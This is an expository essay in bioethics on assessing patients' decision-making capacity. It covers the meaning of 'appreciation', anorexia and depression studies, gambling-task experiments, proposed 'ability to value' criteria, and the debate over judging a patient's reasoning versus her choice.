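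The two approaches differ most over pessimism. Gutheil and Bursztajn (1986), in *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence*, warn that inexperienced assessors find patients competent if they speak coherently and state plausible facts, even when illness has severely impaired their decision-making. Saks rejects their position for patients who expect a treatment to fail. Nobody can be sure how a treatment will affect a particular person, so she would let such patients decide even if depression explains their pessimism. Grisso and Appelbaum's conditions would disqualify some of them, because depression can distort a patient's view of her own chances as badly as psychosis distorted Northern's view of her feet.

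### Insight

Some writers trace the appreciation requirement to an older legal requirement that a patient have "insight" into the circumstances of the decision. In psychiatry, insight mainly means recognising that one is ill. Northern did not recognise that she had gangrene, so she fails on this definition too. Her surgeons did not need her to recognise that she had a mental disorder, because a patient can deny being mentally ill and still know that she has gangrene.

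The definition of appreciation matters far more when the proposed treatment is psychiatric. Under an Alaska statute that Berg and colleagues cite, a patient who denies a disorder despite substantial evidence of it lacks appreciation, and the denial is evidence of incompetence. Berg and colleagues similarly argue that appreciation should be required because people who do not know they are sick cannot properly weigh the risks and benefits of treatment.

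Saks disagrees, although she concedes that most commentators on the question are against her. Psychiatrists disagree about diagnoses and about what mental illness is, so a patient can doubt a diagnosis without having lost touch with reality. Schizophrenia often develops so gradually that a patient's inner life seems to him much as it always was, and nobody called him ill before. He may also want to avoid the stigma of the diagnosis. Physically ill people often deny how ill they are, and there is some evidence that denial helps them. Saks adds that a decision about psychiatric treatment depends mainly on how patients feel, which they know better than anyone else.

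Even Saks holds that a patient who paces frantically or does not sleep, but denies it, has a patently false belief. She considers him incompetent if he would have taken the drug had he admitted the symptoms. Berg and colleagues do not require a patient to accept the diagnosis. The two sides therefore agree about patients who reject the word "schizophrenia" but admit their symptoms, and about patients who deny symptoms that anyone can see. They disagree about patients whose symptoms are less visible and who say that nothing is wrong with them.

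Saks also considers a patient who believes he has killed millions of people. A critic might argue that his confidence in this belief shows that he cannot judge his own mental health. She answers that the belief shows only that he cannot judge whether he is a murderer. He has some reason to think his mind is sound, because most of his beliefs have proved reliable. This answer is weak if the proposed drug is meant to treat that belief, because a patient who is sure he committed the killings cannot see what he would gain from a drug that might rid him of the belief.

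Hawkins extends the idea of insight further, so that a person with no mental illness can lack it. People overwhelmed by bad news often do not realise that things will probably look different to them later, and she thinks some of them may fail the appreciation requirement for that reason.

### Imagining each outcome

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think appreciation requires more than accurate beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes their view that it includes grasping what it would be like, and "feel" like, to be in possible future states. Patients must also use this understanding when they decide. Northern fails this requirement too, since her psychiatrist reported that she would not consider any plans for the future.

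A small change to her case shows how this definition differs from the others. Suppose she had accepted that her feet were dead and that she would probably die, but had refused surgery because she could not bear to live without feet. Her beliefs about her illness would be accurate, and under the other definitions she would be free to refuse. Buchanan and Brock would also want to know whether she had grasped what life without feet would be like. The MacCAT-T partly covers this under reasoning, where patients get credit for foreseeing effects on their everyday life. But a patient can predict that she will need a wheelchair without any idea of how she will feel about it after a year. According to the encyclopedia entry, there is no easy way to find out whether she has such an idea.

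The main objection is based on numerous studies finding that most people are very bad at affective forecasting, or predicting their own future feelings. If capacity required accurate forecasts, most adults would lack capacity, and any account with that result is unacceptable. The surgeons and judges who thought Northern should have the operation might have failed this test too, since they would also have been guessing what it is like to lose both feet.

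Hawkins defines overall capacity as the ability to track one's own interests at least as well as most people can. A defender of Buchanan and Brock could rescue the requirement by setting the same benchmark for imagining outcomes. Almost everyone would then pass, but a patient who was far worse than most people at imagining them would not.

Hawkins's example of Donna, adapted from a case described by Jodi Halpern, shows whom this might apply to. Donna is an artist in her fifties with diabetes. She became depressed after surgeons amputated one leg, but she recovered and enjoyed her life again. Years later she has the other leg amputated, and while she is in hospital, her husband tells her he is leaving her for someone else. She then accepts only comfort care and refuses even routine antibiotics. A psychiatrist finds that she has all four abilities, and she dies of an infection.

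Donna knows that she may die and that antibiotics would probably prevent it, but she is mistaken about what her life would be like if she lived. Following Halpern, Hawkins suggests that extreme emotion gives people in Donna's position false beliefs about their future that no evidence can change while the emotion lasts. Donna had already adjusted to one amputation, so she had better evidence than most people that she could recover from a disaster.

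Donna's beliefs about her future might seem to meet Grisso and Appelbaum's conditions, since they are false, result from disordered feeling and lead her to refuse treatment. Hawkins thinks assessors are unlikely to apply the model this way, because Donna's grim outlook mainly changes what she wants, and the model does not allow assessors to question what a patient wants. Bursztajn, Harding and colleagues, in *Beyond Cognition*, also argue that disordered emotional states can impair competence.

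### How the definition changes who passes

The table applies the definitions to Northern, Donna and two invented patients. One is a woman with depression who accepts her diagnosis but is certain she is too ill for any treatment to help. The other is a man who denies he is mentally ill but admits he hears voices and wants a drug to stop them.

| | Northern | Woman with depression | Man who hears voices | Donna |
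|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grisso and Appelbaum's three conditions | Fails | Fails if depression has badly distorted her view of her chances | Passes | Passes, on Hawkins's reading |
| Saks's patently false beliefs | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Insight into one's illness | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Buchanan and Brock's imagined outcomes | Fails | Probably fails | Passes if he can imagine life with and without the voices | Fails |
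| Abernethy's general incompetence | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Only Abernethy's standard would let Northern decide. The man who hears voices lacks appreciation only if it means insight, and Donna lacks it only if it means imagining each outcome. The woman with depression comes closest to meeting half of the definitions and failing the other half.

How appreciation is defined also affects comparisons between groups of patients. Based on the MacArthur results, poor appreciation would be about eight times as common in schizophrenia as in depression if appreciation meant insight, but about equally common in both if it meant seeing the value of treatment.

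Two instruments meant to measure appreciation could also give different results for Northern. She would probably score 0 out of 4 on the MacCAT-T, where the questions would be about her own gangrene and surgery. She might well get full marks on the CCTI, where the questions are about the consequences of choices in invented cases, because she answered questions accurately and had a good memory. Both scores would be correct under the instruments' own rules, but a hospital that used only the CCTI could conclude that her appreciation was intact.

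The 2025 review *Assessment of decisional capacity* leaves open whether such differences reflect separate concepts of capacity or only interpretations of one concept. Northern's case suggests the differences are not just in wording, because a question about an invented illness, however worded, would not reveal what she believed about her own feet. Instruments that test both acknowledgement and foresight are safer, provided the assessor does not let a good answer about consequences make up for a delusion about the illness.

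## Interviews and laboratory studies on emotion and values

Anyone who looked at Mary Northern's feet could tell that she was wrong about their condition. Other patients describe their illness accurately, accept that it may kill them and argue coherently for refusing treatment, yet their clinicians doubt their capacity to decide. If these doubts are justified, a person can have all four abilities and still lack capacity. Researchers have looked for patients who raise such doubts among people with anorexia, depression and brain injuries.

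### Ten young women with anorexia

People with anorexia nervosa starve themselves to be thin, and some die. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope, Anne Stewart and colleagues interviewed ten young women with the illness about how they understood it, why they wanted to lose so much weight and what might lead them to refuse treatment. They also gave the women the MacCAT-T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the women showed high levels of understanding and reasoning and scored about the same as healthy people.

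In the longer interviews, most of the women clearly meant to go on losing weight. They said thinness mattered more to them than family, friends, education, work and even life. One woman had not wanted to die, but she said, "I wanted to lose weight, that was the main thing."

A patient can get full marks on the MacCAT-T even if she would rather die than gain weight. Suppose she can explain that she is starving, believes that she may die and agrees that tube feeding would probably save her, but refuses it because of the weight she would gain. Her refusal follows from what she says she cares about, so it need not lower her score.

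Tan and her colleagues suggested that "pathological values", meaning values caused by a mental disorder, may compromise the capacity of a patient who values something more than life. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion also has such a priority, but it comes from her faith rather than an illness.

Ten interviews can show that high scores and alarming priorities occur together, but they are too few to show how often. Vollmann (2006) adds in *But I Don't Feel It* that the difficulties the women described had no apparent relation to their MacCAT-T scores or their answers on symptom questionnaires. He finds the result interesting because studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia using the MacCAT-T had found limited competence in more patients than clinical judgement had.

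According to *Problems of Control*, the women also reported serious difficulty eating and accepting treatment, even if they wanted to. A woman in that position may have ordinary values but be unable to act on them. English judges can count such a compulsion as an inability to use or weigh information, and in *A LA v E* the court relied on a fear of gaining weight that "overpowers all other thoughts". The four-abilities model has no equally obvious place for this compulsion, since a patient might compare her options well, say she will eat and then find that she can't.

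Hope, Tan and colleagues later compared the feelings of people with anorexia to an optical illusion. A stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and a woman may likewise feel fat while knowing she is dangerously thin. When she has to choose, the feeling is more vivid than the danger, so she refuses treatment. If her doctor asks why, the only logical reason she can offer is that she would rather risk death than put on weight. Hope and colleagues think she may have constructed this preference to satisfy the doctor.

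This is a problem for any structured interview, because the assessor would record the preference as one of her values and not question it. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, which concerns consent to research on brain implants, recommends following a standard instrument with a longer conversation about the volunteer's motivations, hopes and expectations. A longer conversation would give her more chances to contradict herself, but the assessor would still not know which of her statements to believe.

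### Whether appreciation already covers these patients

Grisso and Appelbaum (2006) replied in *Appreciating Anorexia* that the interview study advanced thinking about appreciation but did not require a new element. Their view fits some patients well. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports the argument that people with anorexia who do not want to die may fail to see that their risk of death is imminent. Someone who makes that mistake because of her illness lacks appreciation in the ordinary sense.

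The reply is less convincing for a woman who expects to die within weeks and still refuses food, because she has no false belief for an assessor to find. Grisso and Appelbaum would have to extend appreciation from what she believes to how much she cares about it, and an assessor testing appreciation would then be judging her values. Tan, Stewart and Hope (2009), in *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept*, recall their earlier argument that the existing account of appreciation did not entirely capture pathological values.

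The philosopher Demian Whiting objected to the whole proposal, arguing that the usual criteria are correct and should not be expanded to require the absence of pathological values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is too simple to argue that these values leave the usual abilities intact and so cannot count against capacity. That argument assumes that no other ability matters, which is the point in dispute.

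Tan and colleagues replied that there was no agreed list of criteria for Whiting to defend. He mentioned appreciation only in brackets after understanding, and he thought the usual criteria left out pathological values, whereas Grisso and Appelbaum thought appreciation included them. Tan and colleagues also noted that Whiting seemed to leave room for compulsory treatment on some ground other than incapacity. They cared most about whether a patient's reasons for refusing could justify overriding her, whatever the justification is called. England already has a separate Mental Health Act for involuntary treatment of mental disorder, so the law can also treat capacity and compulsion as separate questions.

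The encyclopedia entry raises three further difficulties, which seem more damaging than Whiting's. First, even if an illness has caused a value, one must still explain how the value harms decision-making. A heart attack might lead a man to care more about his children and less about work, but no one would call him incapable for that. Second, if all patients with anorexia have these values, the proposal implies that all of them lack the capacity to refuse treatment, so the diagnosis alone would establish incapacity. Third, doctors define anorexia partly by the strong desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire is close to saying that the desire causes itself.

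Patients have made a similar complaint about practice. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* cites arguments that some assessors presume that a patient lacks capacity because she has anorexia, and that some do not engage with her reasoning.

### Seventy women in the Netherlands

In a larger Dutch study, *Mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa*, Elzakkers, Danner and colleagues (2016) assessed 70 women with severe anorexia. Their average age was 27, and they had been ill for nearly nine years on average. About a third had diminished capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* reports that clinicians found full capacity in 46 women and diminished capacity in 24, while the MacCAT-T gave 43 and 25.

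The similar totals suggest that the MacCAT-T did not pass large numbers of patients whom experienced psychiatrists would have judged to lack capacity, but they do not prove that both methods identified the same women. The psychiatrists may also have shared the MacCAT-T designers' assumptions about what to look for.

The women with diminished capacity tended to have a lower weight, poorer social functioning and less appreciation of their illness and treatment. They also had more trouble with set shifting, or switching from one rule or way of thinking to another. In *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, van Elburg, Danner and colleagues (2021) conclude that the diminished capacity stemmed from poor appreciation. They define appreciation as the value patients assign to their illness or treatment, which would be close to what Tan and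 her colleagues had in mind. But the MacCAT-T does not measure what patients value, so the low scores more probably came from women who doubted that they were ill or that treatment could help.

If so, about a third of these patients did not meet the model's existing standard, and explaining why does not require a fifth ability. The dispute concerns the other two thirds, who either could decide about treatment or had a problem that both the psychiatrists and the instrument missed. The study had no independent standard to determine which.

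The researchers followed 56 of the women for one year and 50 for two. Appreciation in the group with diminished capacity stayed lower than in the others even when the women gained weight. Starvation therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, though the loss of 20 women by the second year might have affected the result.

### Depression and not caring about risk

A depressed person's refusal of treatment can be hard to recognise as a symptom. Appelbaum and a colleague wrote that depression can look like "Just the way I would think if it happened to me". Hindmarch and colleagues describe a man, called John Smith in the literature, who had progressive but treatable respiratory failure. He refused treatment for it and died. His doctors knew he was severely depressed, but nobody had tried to treat the depression.

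People with depression mostly score well on tests of decision-making capacity. In 1999, Appelbaum, Grisso and colleagues gave the MacCAT-CR to 26 women with moderate depression who had joined a study of long-term psychotherapy as outpatients. The women averaged 23.3 out of 26 on understanding, 4.9 out of 6 on appreciation and 6.5 out of 8 on reasoning, and the more depressed women did no worse. Their usual mistake on appreciation, a common one, was to think that their own needs would affect their treatment, when the researchers would decide at random how often they saw the therapist.

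The women were a favourable sample because they had heard two full explanations of the study before the interview and had all agreed to take part. Their scores on a depression scale were also between 15 and 25, so the study could hardly have detected an effect that appears only in severe illness.

Hindmarch and colleagues report that clinicians who used the MacCAT-T as part of their assessment judged 31 per cent of 67 psychiatric inpatients with depression to lack capacity to decide about medication or hospital care. In a related study of 64 inpatients without psychosis, most of whom had depression, depressed mood was about one and a quarter standard deviations worse in those who lacked capacity than in those who had it.

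The philosopher Carl Elliott argued in 1997 that good scores do not rule out the main worry, which is that a depressed person may know that an experiment is dangerous, accept that the danger applies to her and not care. He thought that people need at least a minimal concern for their own welfare to be accountable for volunteering. He also required that the decision reflect the person's true self and not the depression.

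The outpatient study cannot test his claim, because psychotherapy carries little danger and the MacCAT-CR has no question about whether a volunteer minds being harmed. Hindmarch and colleagues describe a 2004 study that came a little closer, in which Cohen and colleagues asked 20 inpatients with depression about two research projects, one riskier than the other. The patients scored well on both, but the scores again measured how well they grasped and compared the facts. A better test would be to ask severely depressed people how much a serious risk matters to them, then ask them again after they recover.

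Even if a patient's answer changed greatly between depression and recovery, Elliott would still need a requirement that does not exclude healthy people who care little about their own safety, such as some mountaineers and volunteers who accept danger for the sake of others. He would also have to explain why the patient's answer after recovery reveals her true self and her answer while depressed does not. That would be harder if she had been depressed for most of her adult life.

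### The sense of the future

Some writers attribute the problem to how depressed people see the future. The philosopher and psychiatrist Gerben Meynen argued that a competent person understands a situation as a network of possibilities, and that mood affects which possibilities she can see. A depressed patient may then carefully compare the options she sees but miss others because of her illness.

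Gareth Owen and colleagues interviewed people with severe depression and people with milder depression about their decisions. They reported in 2015 that the severely depressed patients had lost some of the time-related abilities that a decision requires, while the others had largely kept them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites this work to support the suggestion that assessors may need to consider whether severely depressed people can project themselves into the future. Such interviews can reveal a difficulty that no rating scale covers, but they depend heavily on how researchers interpret what patients say, and they do not establish how much of the ability a person needs.

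The psychiatrist and philosopher Jodi Halpern explains what goes wrong more specifically, using a patient called Ms G, on whom Hawkins based the case of Donna. Like Donna, Ms G was certain that her future would be nothing but misery, and no evidence could change her mind. Halpern calls this state a "concretized emotion-belief complex". Ms G could appear to deliberate, but the outcome was already fixed by her conviction.

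Halpern's remedy is to require patients to think through alternatives in a way that responds to evidence. Its advantage is that an assessor can try it at the bedside. The assessor could ask Ms G what would change her mind, or remind her of an earlier loss she had recovered from, and see whether this makes any difference. A patient who replies that she recovered last time but no longer has the strength has at least taken the evidence into account.

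Hope can be as rigid as despair, which is a problem for Halpern's standard. A man with advanced cancer may consent to chemotherapy because he is certain it will cure him, whatever his doctors tell him. By Halpern's standard, he may not appreciate his situation either. But he agrees to the treatment his doctors propose, so in practice her test would be applied mainly to pessimists.

### Brain injury and the gambling experiments

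Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, can leave a person intelligent and well informed but disastrous at running their own life. In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues published a card game that reproduced this in the laboratory. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Each card in two of the decks pays $100, and each card in the other two pays $50, but some cards also carry a fine. Over ten cards, the average results are:

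high-paying decks: 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250

low-paying decks: 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250

Healthy players began with the high-paying decks and gradually moved to the others. The patients kept going back to the high-paying decks, even though they lost money on them.

A second experiment, published in 1997, measured how much players sweated before each choice. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, even when they could not yet say what was wrong with it, but the patients never showed this response. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, while three of the ten healthy players never worked it out but still chose well. Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis proposes that bodily feelings learned from past outcomes steer people away from bad options. If he is right, someone could answer every question in a capacity interview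 correctly and still lack something needed to make decisions.

Later experiments weakened this explanation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players in more detail and found that those who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain why. That removed much of the evidence that feelings guide people before knowledge does. A year later, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks begin with large gains, so players first learn to prefer them and then have to unlearn that preference. When they reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients' problem in the original game may have been difficulty changing a learned preference rather than a missing emotional signal.

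The same doubt affects the research on anorexia. *Alexithymia and Treatment Outcome in Anorexia Nervosa* records that the Dutch follow-up study used the gambling task. Van Elburg and colleagues report that women with diminished capacity kept making poor decisions for two years, even after the researchers adjusted for weight, depression and difficulty identifying feelings. The researchers connect this with "gut feeling" and disturbed emotion. But these women had also been worse at set shifting, and being slow to switch rules could be enough to make someone do badly at the task.

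The game also differs from most medical decisions. Players learn the odds by repeatedly losing money, whereas Ruth, the invented heart patient, hears the odds from her surgeon and chooses once. A person could do very poorly at the game and still be adequate at making a medical decision. The experiments are therefore more useful for raising suspicion about a person's capacity than for testing it.

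Interviews with patients provide more direct evidence. In 2017, Owen and colleagues reported detailed conversations with six people whose personalities had changed after a brain injury. Some could describe their own deficits quite well in conversation but did not reliably use this knowledge when making a decision. Owen and colleagues concluded that awareness helps a person appreciate or weigh information only if it is "online", or active at the moment of choosing.

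English judges have come across the same gap. One of the abilities Kane and colleagues found in the judgments is thinking a decision through without acting on impulse. They note that a lack of this ability may show only in real life, where something in the person's surroundings prevents him from using what he knows. For example, a man might explain in a quiet office why he should not give money to strangers, then hand over his savings the next time a stranger asks.

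An assessor who relies on a single interview will tend to overrate the capacity of someone who knows what he should do but doesn't act on it, so reports from family or carers about his behaviour are useful. These reports need careful interpretation, because many people with healthy brains know they should stop smoking and don't. A gap between knowledge and action counts as incapacity only if it is much wider than in most adults and an impairment explains it.

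### Proposals for a fifth ability

Louis Charland argued in the 1990s that capacity requires emotion as well as thought. He reasoned that a creature with no feelings would not care about anything and would have no basis for choosing. It might understand that surgery would prolong its life but have no view on whether that was good. In *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence* (2007), Charland agrees with Tan and her colleagues that some notion of pathological value is needed, and holds that a test must incorporate values to help in medical practice.

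Charland shows that some ability to feel is necessary for decision-making capacity, but this requirement excludes almost nobody, because nearly all patients have some feelings. The patients who worry clinicians usually have strong ones. To address these cases, Charland would need to require suitable emotions, which is much harder to defend.

In his 1998 reply, Appelbaum accepted that emotions may aid decision-making, and that there might be a better case than Charland's for taking them into account. But he thought an emotional ability should not be added to the legal standard until researchers had shown what difference it would make. His caution looks sensible, because the gambling experiments were then among the best evidence that decisions need emotion, and Maia and McClelland challenged Damasio's explanation of them six years later.

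Robin Mackenzie and John Watts warned in 2011 that an emotional requirement might help some depressed patients but take the right to decide away from autistic people and others whose emotional responses differ from the norm. An autistic man might discuss his own possible death in a flat voice, without visible distress. An assessor who expects fear could mistake its absence for an impairment, even though the man understands the risk and has made a sensible decision about it.

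The deepest difficulty is that no one has found a neutral way to tell good emotional influence from bad. Suppose Ruth is terrified of having a stroke. Her doctors will probably think the terror useful if it leads her to take her blood pressure tablets, but may say it has clouded her judgement if it leads her to refuse the valve operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that people tend to call an emotion's influence bad when they dislike the resulting decision. An assessor who did this would breach value neutrality.

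In 2016, the psychiatrist Scott Kim tried to avoid this problem by asking where a patient's values come from. His "ability to value" is the ability to bring one's authentic values to a decision. The assessor first considers whether the values behind the choice belong to the patient or whether she is acting out of character. If they do not seem to be hers, the assessor looks for evidence that they appeared with a mental disorder or an event in its course. Ruth might have said for years that she would do anything to see her granddaughter finish school. If she stopped taking an antidepressant three weeks ago and now wants to die, Kim would treat the timing as a reason for concern.

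This does not judge the content of her values, so it would not count against a lifelong recluse or a devout Jehovah's Witness. It also resembles the way assessors already handle appreciation, where they ask whether an illness or a religious upbringing explains a patient's disbelief. But an illness may also give someone good reasons to change her mind. A patient who has been through one long recovery may refuse a second because she now knows what it involves, and to an observer her change of mind could look just like Ruth's.

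Kim's test would also miss many of the patients who prompted the search for a fifth ability. Anorexia often begins before a girl has settled values of her own, so an assessor has no earlier values to compare with her current ones. Tan, Hope and Stewart found that many young women with anorexia regarded it as an essential part of who they were. An assessor who called their values inauthentic would have to overrule them about their own identity. Kim recommends great caution and does not think an impaired ability to value is enough for a finding of incapacity. Hawkins objects that, because of his caution, many patients who seem intuitively to lack capacity would still be judged to have it.

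A more recent paper, *The ability to value*, also proposes an additional criterion. It rejects judging patients by the content of their values, since clinicians have no standing to decide which values are correct, and focuses instead on conflict between them. Many patients with anorexia, for example, place a very high value on being thin but also do not want to die or suffer the effects of starvation. As the paper accepts, conflict alone cannot show incapacity, because most people who face a hard choice feel pulled in more than one direction, as Ruth does in wanting both a longer life and no risk of a stroke.

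Some English judges already use something like a fifth ability. Among the reasons that Kane and colleagues identified is the ability "to value or care". A person lacks it if she can apply the information to herself but is unable to care about what is at stake, which is very nearly Elliott's description of the depressed volunteer. Kane and colleagues insist that this differs from caring about other things than the assessor does. The distinction is clear in theory but harder to apply. A woman who says that she does not mind dying may be unable to care or may care more about other things, and the judge has to infer which from the rest of her life.

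## Arguments over judging the process or the choice

Under a process standard, an assessor judges how a patient decides and ignores what she decides. The four-abilities model is a process standard, since it has no test of whether the choice is reasonable, and adding most of the proposed fifth abilities would not change that. Under an outcome standard, the assessor also considers the choice itself, and a bad enough choice can count towards a finding of incapacity or even settle it. Under an extreme version, nobody could competently choose to die.

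### Two refusals that a process standard protects

A Jehovah's Witness refuses a life-saving blood transfusion because his religion forbids it. A woman who has spent years on dialysis and cannot have a transplant finds her life unbearable and asks to stop, knowing that she will die. Most patients in her position would continue dialysis, and doctors might think both choices terrible. If a terrible choice were enough to show incapacity, both patients could lose the right to refuse treatment.

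Under a process standard, the assessor asks whether the choice makes sense given the patient's own beliefs and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this "internal" rationality. The beliefs and values behind the decision must be consistent, and the patient must be able to rank her aims, revise the ranking as circumstances change and recognise which option serves those aims best. The Witness ranks obedience to God above survival, and the dialysis patient ranks relief from suffering above a longer life. Each refusal follows from the patient's own ranking, which the assessor does not have to share.

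An English judge defended this approach in a case about a refusal of life-saving treatment. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, the judge warned that judging the merits of such a refusal would risk "penalising individuality and demanding conformity" in a society that tolerates many views.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 is slightly less clear. It says nobody is to be treated as unable to decide "merely" because a decision is unwise, which could mean that an unwise decision may count towards a finding of incapacity if something else does too. A review of *A Clinician's Brief Guide to the Mental Capacity Act* accepts that this reading is arguable. But the guide goes further and says the threshold for capacity depends partly on the harm a decision would cause, and the reviewer thinks this goes against the spirit of the Act.

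### A refusal of electroconvulsive therapy

The psychiatrist Charles Culver and the philosopher Bernard Gert thought a process standard gives the wrong answer for some patients. Their example is a severely depressed woman whose illness has not responded to any other treatment. Her doctors recommend electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which passes a current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient to cause a seizure. She agreed to it once before, and it helped. Now she is so afraid of it that she would rather die.

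She could pass any test of internal rationality, because avoiding ECT is what she currently cares about most and refusing it achieves that. Someone might object that fear has changed what she values most, and that this is a flaw in the process. That would be hard to prove, and even if it were true, her refusal would still fit the values she has now.

Culver and Gert therefore argue that a choice can be irrational because of its content. This woman would accept terrible harm to avoid a treatment that has already helped her, and they think a choice that harmful is grounds for finding her incompetent. They do not want doctors to declare every refusal irrational, so their standard is how "most reasonable people would judge" the choice, regardless of her own doctor's opinion.

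The usual reply is that this lets the majority's values decide. Culver and Gert can protect the Jehovah's Witness because many people now accept that others may refuse treatment for religious reasons. But his freedom to refuse would then depend on the majority's tolerance, which might not extend to a patient with an equally sincere but unfamiliar belief. The dialysis patient would be less protected still, because reasonable people disagree about how much suffering makes life not worth prolonging, and any answer written into the standard would bind patients who reject it.

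This is a good reason not to adopt Culver and Gert's general rule, but it does not show that the woman who fears ECT can decide. Her case differs from the dialysis patient's because her own recovery is evidence, independent of majority opinion, that the treatment could make her life better.

### Judgments of substance inside a process standard

Some critics doubt that an assessor can judge the process without judging the choice. In *Unreasonable reasons*, Banner (2012) makes this argument about the English requirement that a patient be able to "use or weigh" information. She imagines telling a man at traffic lights that a lorry is speeding through the red lights towards them. He understands her, then steps into its path. She cannot see his reasoning, but she concludes that he failed to use what she told him, because someone who wanted to live would have stayed where he was. If he had meant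 to die, the same step would suggest that he had used the information.

The same difficulty arises with Ruth, the invented heart patient. Suppose she says, "I know I could have a stroke, but it doesn't bother me." One assessor decides that she has considered the risk and given it little weight, while another decides that she has not weighed it at all. They disagree about how much a risk of stroke ought to matter to someone in her position.

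Banner's "ought" limits only which ways of deciding could reasonably follow from the information, and she does not conclude that assessors should look for the right choice. She thinks assessors make such judgments about beliefs, values and emotions. One English patient refused an emergency caesarean because she denied being pregnant. Another refused a hysterectomy because she wanted children and believed she had none, although she had two adult children. In a third case, a chronically depressed woman who refused to eat explained her reasons so clearly that the judge took her "acute self-analysis" as grounds for doubting that she had made a true choice.

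The first two cases fit the four-abilities model, which already treats such beliefs as failures of appreciation. The third is a problem for the model because the woman did well on everything a process standard tests, and the judge counted her performance against her. Banner offers no rule for such cases and doubts that anyone could write one. She hopes only that clinicians who notice themselves making these judgments will examine them.

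Banner and Szmukler (2013), in *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, offer more practical guidance, borrowed from the philosopher Donald Davidson. His principle of charity is that we can interpret other people only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true and consistent with one another. An assessor who followed it would try hard to make sense of Ruth's remark before treating it as a sign of disturbed thinking.

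In *Hidden Substance*, Freyenhagen and O'Shea make a broader criticism. They define a neutral account of autonomy as one that holds people only to values and norms they accept themselves. They argue that such an account wrongly counts some people as autonomous when depression, anorexia or schizophrenia has affected how they evaluate things, because they may be acting on the values they now hold.

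Simply excluding people with mental disorders would be far too sweeping, and it would not preserve neutrality, because diagnosis also involves values. One manual's criteria for anankastic (roughly, obsessive) personality disorder include an "undue preoccupation with productivity" and an "unreasonable reluctance" to let others do things. People with this disorder typically see nothing wrong with their behaviour, so the psychiatrist has to apply someone else's idea of what is undue. English law has a version of this problem. Someone with no mental impairment may refuse treatment for an irrational reason or for no reason, so a great deal depends on who counts as impaired.

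The other defence is to test for faults in the process, such as inconsistency or compulsion, and Freyenhagen and O'Shea reject that as well. *The ability to value*, the more recent proposal for a fifth ability, shows the appeal and limits of this defence. It covers a patient with an addiction who concludes that he should not take drugs and then gives in to the impulse. An assessor can call that a failure without any view about drugs, because the patient has acted against his own conclusion. But *The ability to value* counts such a failure as incapacity only if it is "substantial" and an impairment of the mind or brain causes it, so somebody still has to decide how much weakness of will is normal.

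Freyenhagen and O'Shea would rather state the values openly, let the public contest them and keep the history of psychiatric abuse in mind. They admit that their case against neutrality rests mainly on intuitions about particular patients. Someone who thinks a person with severe depression can competently refuse treatment will not accept that a neutral account is wrong when it implies she has capacity.

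### How refusal and risk affect assessors

Assessors do seem to respond to what a patient chooses. An audit of capacity assessments by doctors found that the odds of a finding of incapacity were 21.8 times higher when the patient did not agree to the proposed intervention, and 24.4 times higher when the decision had severe consequences. To see how large the first figure is, suppose that doctors found incapacity in 10 of every 100 patients who agreed. The odds for those patients would be 10 to 90, or 0.11. For patients who did not agree, they would be

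0.11 × 21.8 = 2.4

which means that doctors would find incapacity in about 71 of every 100. The audit also found that doctors assessed capacity infrequently and recorded it poorly, and teaching them about the law had no demonstrable effect.

These figures do not prove that doctors treated refusal as evidence of incapacity. Incapacity can cause a refusal, as it did when Mary Northern mistook her gangrene for soot. Doctors may also have had less reason to look for problems in patients who agreed. An experiment avoids these difficulties by keeping the patient the same and changing only the decision. Fogal and Schwan cite a 2006 experiment in which Scott Kim and colleagues used videos to survey clinicians. The risks and benefits of the decision clearly influenced even those experienced in assessing capacity.

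Whether that influence is a mistake depends on whether the threshold should rise with risk. The argument for raising it is that if only freedom mattered, doctors would follow every choice a patient could express. They assess capacity because they also want to protect people who decide badly, and those people need more protection when a mistake would be worse. If the threshold rises with risk, Ruth might be able to consent to her operation but not to refuse it, because a mistaken refusal is more likely to kill her.

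Critics reply that danger does not change anyone's abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. She is equally skilled whether her place at chef school or only her breakfast depends on the omelette. The example suggests that raising the threshold is a way of protecting people rather than measuring their abilities. A rising threshold also makes the assessment depend on the choice, since an assessor who sets a higher threshold for refusal has to know what Ruth chose before deciding how much ability she needs.

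One compromise keeps the threshold fixed but requires more evidence when the stakes are high. An assessor who is fairly sure that Ruth has capacity might let her choose between two painkillers, but interview her again before accepting her refusal of surgery. In the review by Berens and Kim, 12 publications supported only this version, 7 supported neither this nor raising the threshold, and the rest favoured raising the threshold. Some writers doubt that the two versions differ much in practice. If Ruth's abilities are borderline and the extra interview leaves the assessor unsure, she won't be allowed to make the decision under either version.

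### Capacity as the ability to track one's own interests

Hawkins accepts that the choice sometimes matters but tries to limit when it can count. Her main example is Terence, a hypothetical young man diagnosed with anorexia two years ago. He was stable for a while but is now dangerously thin and will probably die unless he lets doctors feed him. He says he knows he is ill and may die, but would rather die than put on weight. He passes the MacCAT-T, so nobody takes him into hospital, and he dies in his flat several weeks later.

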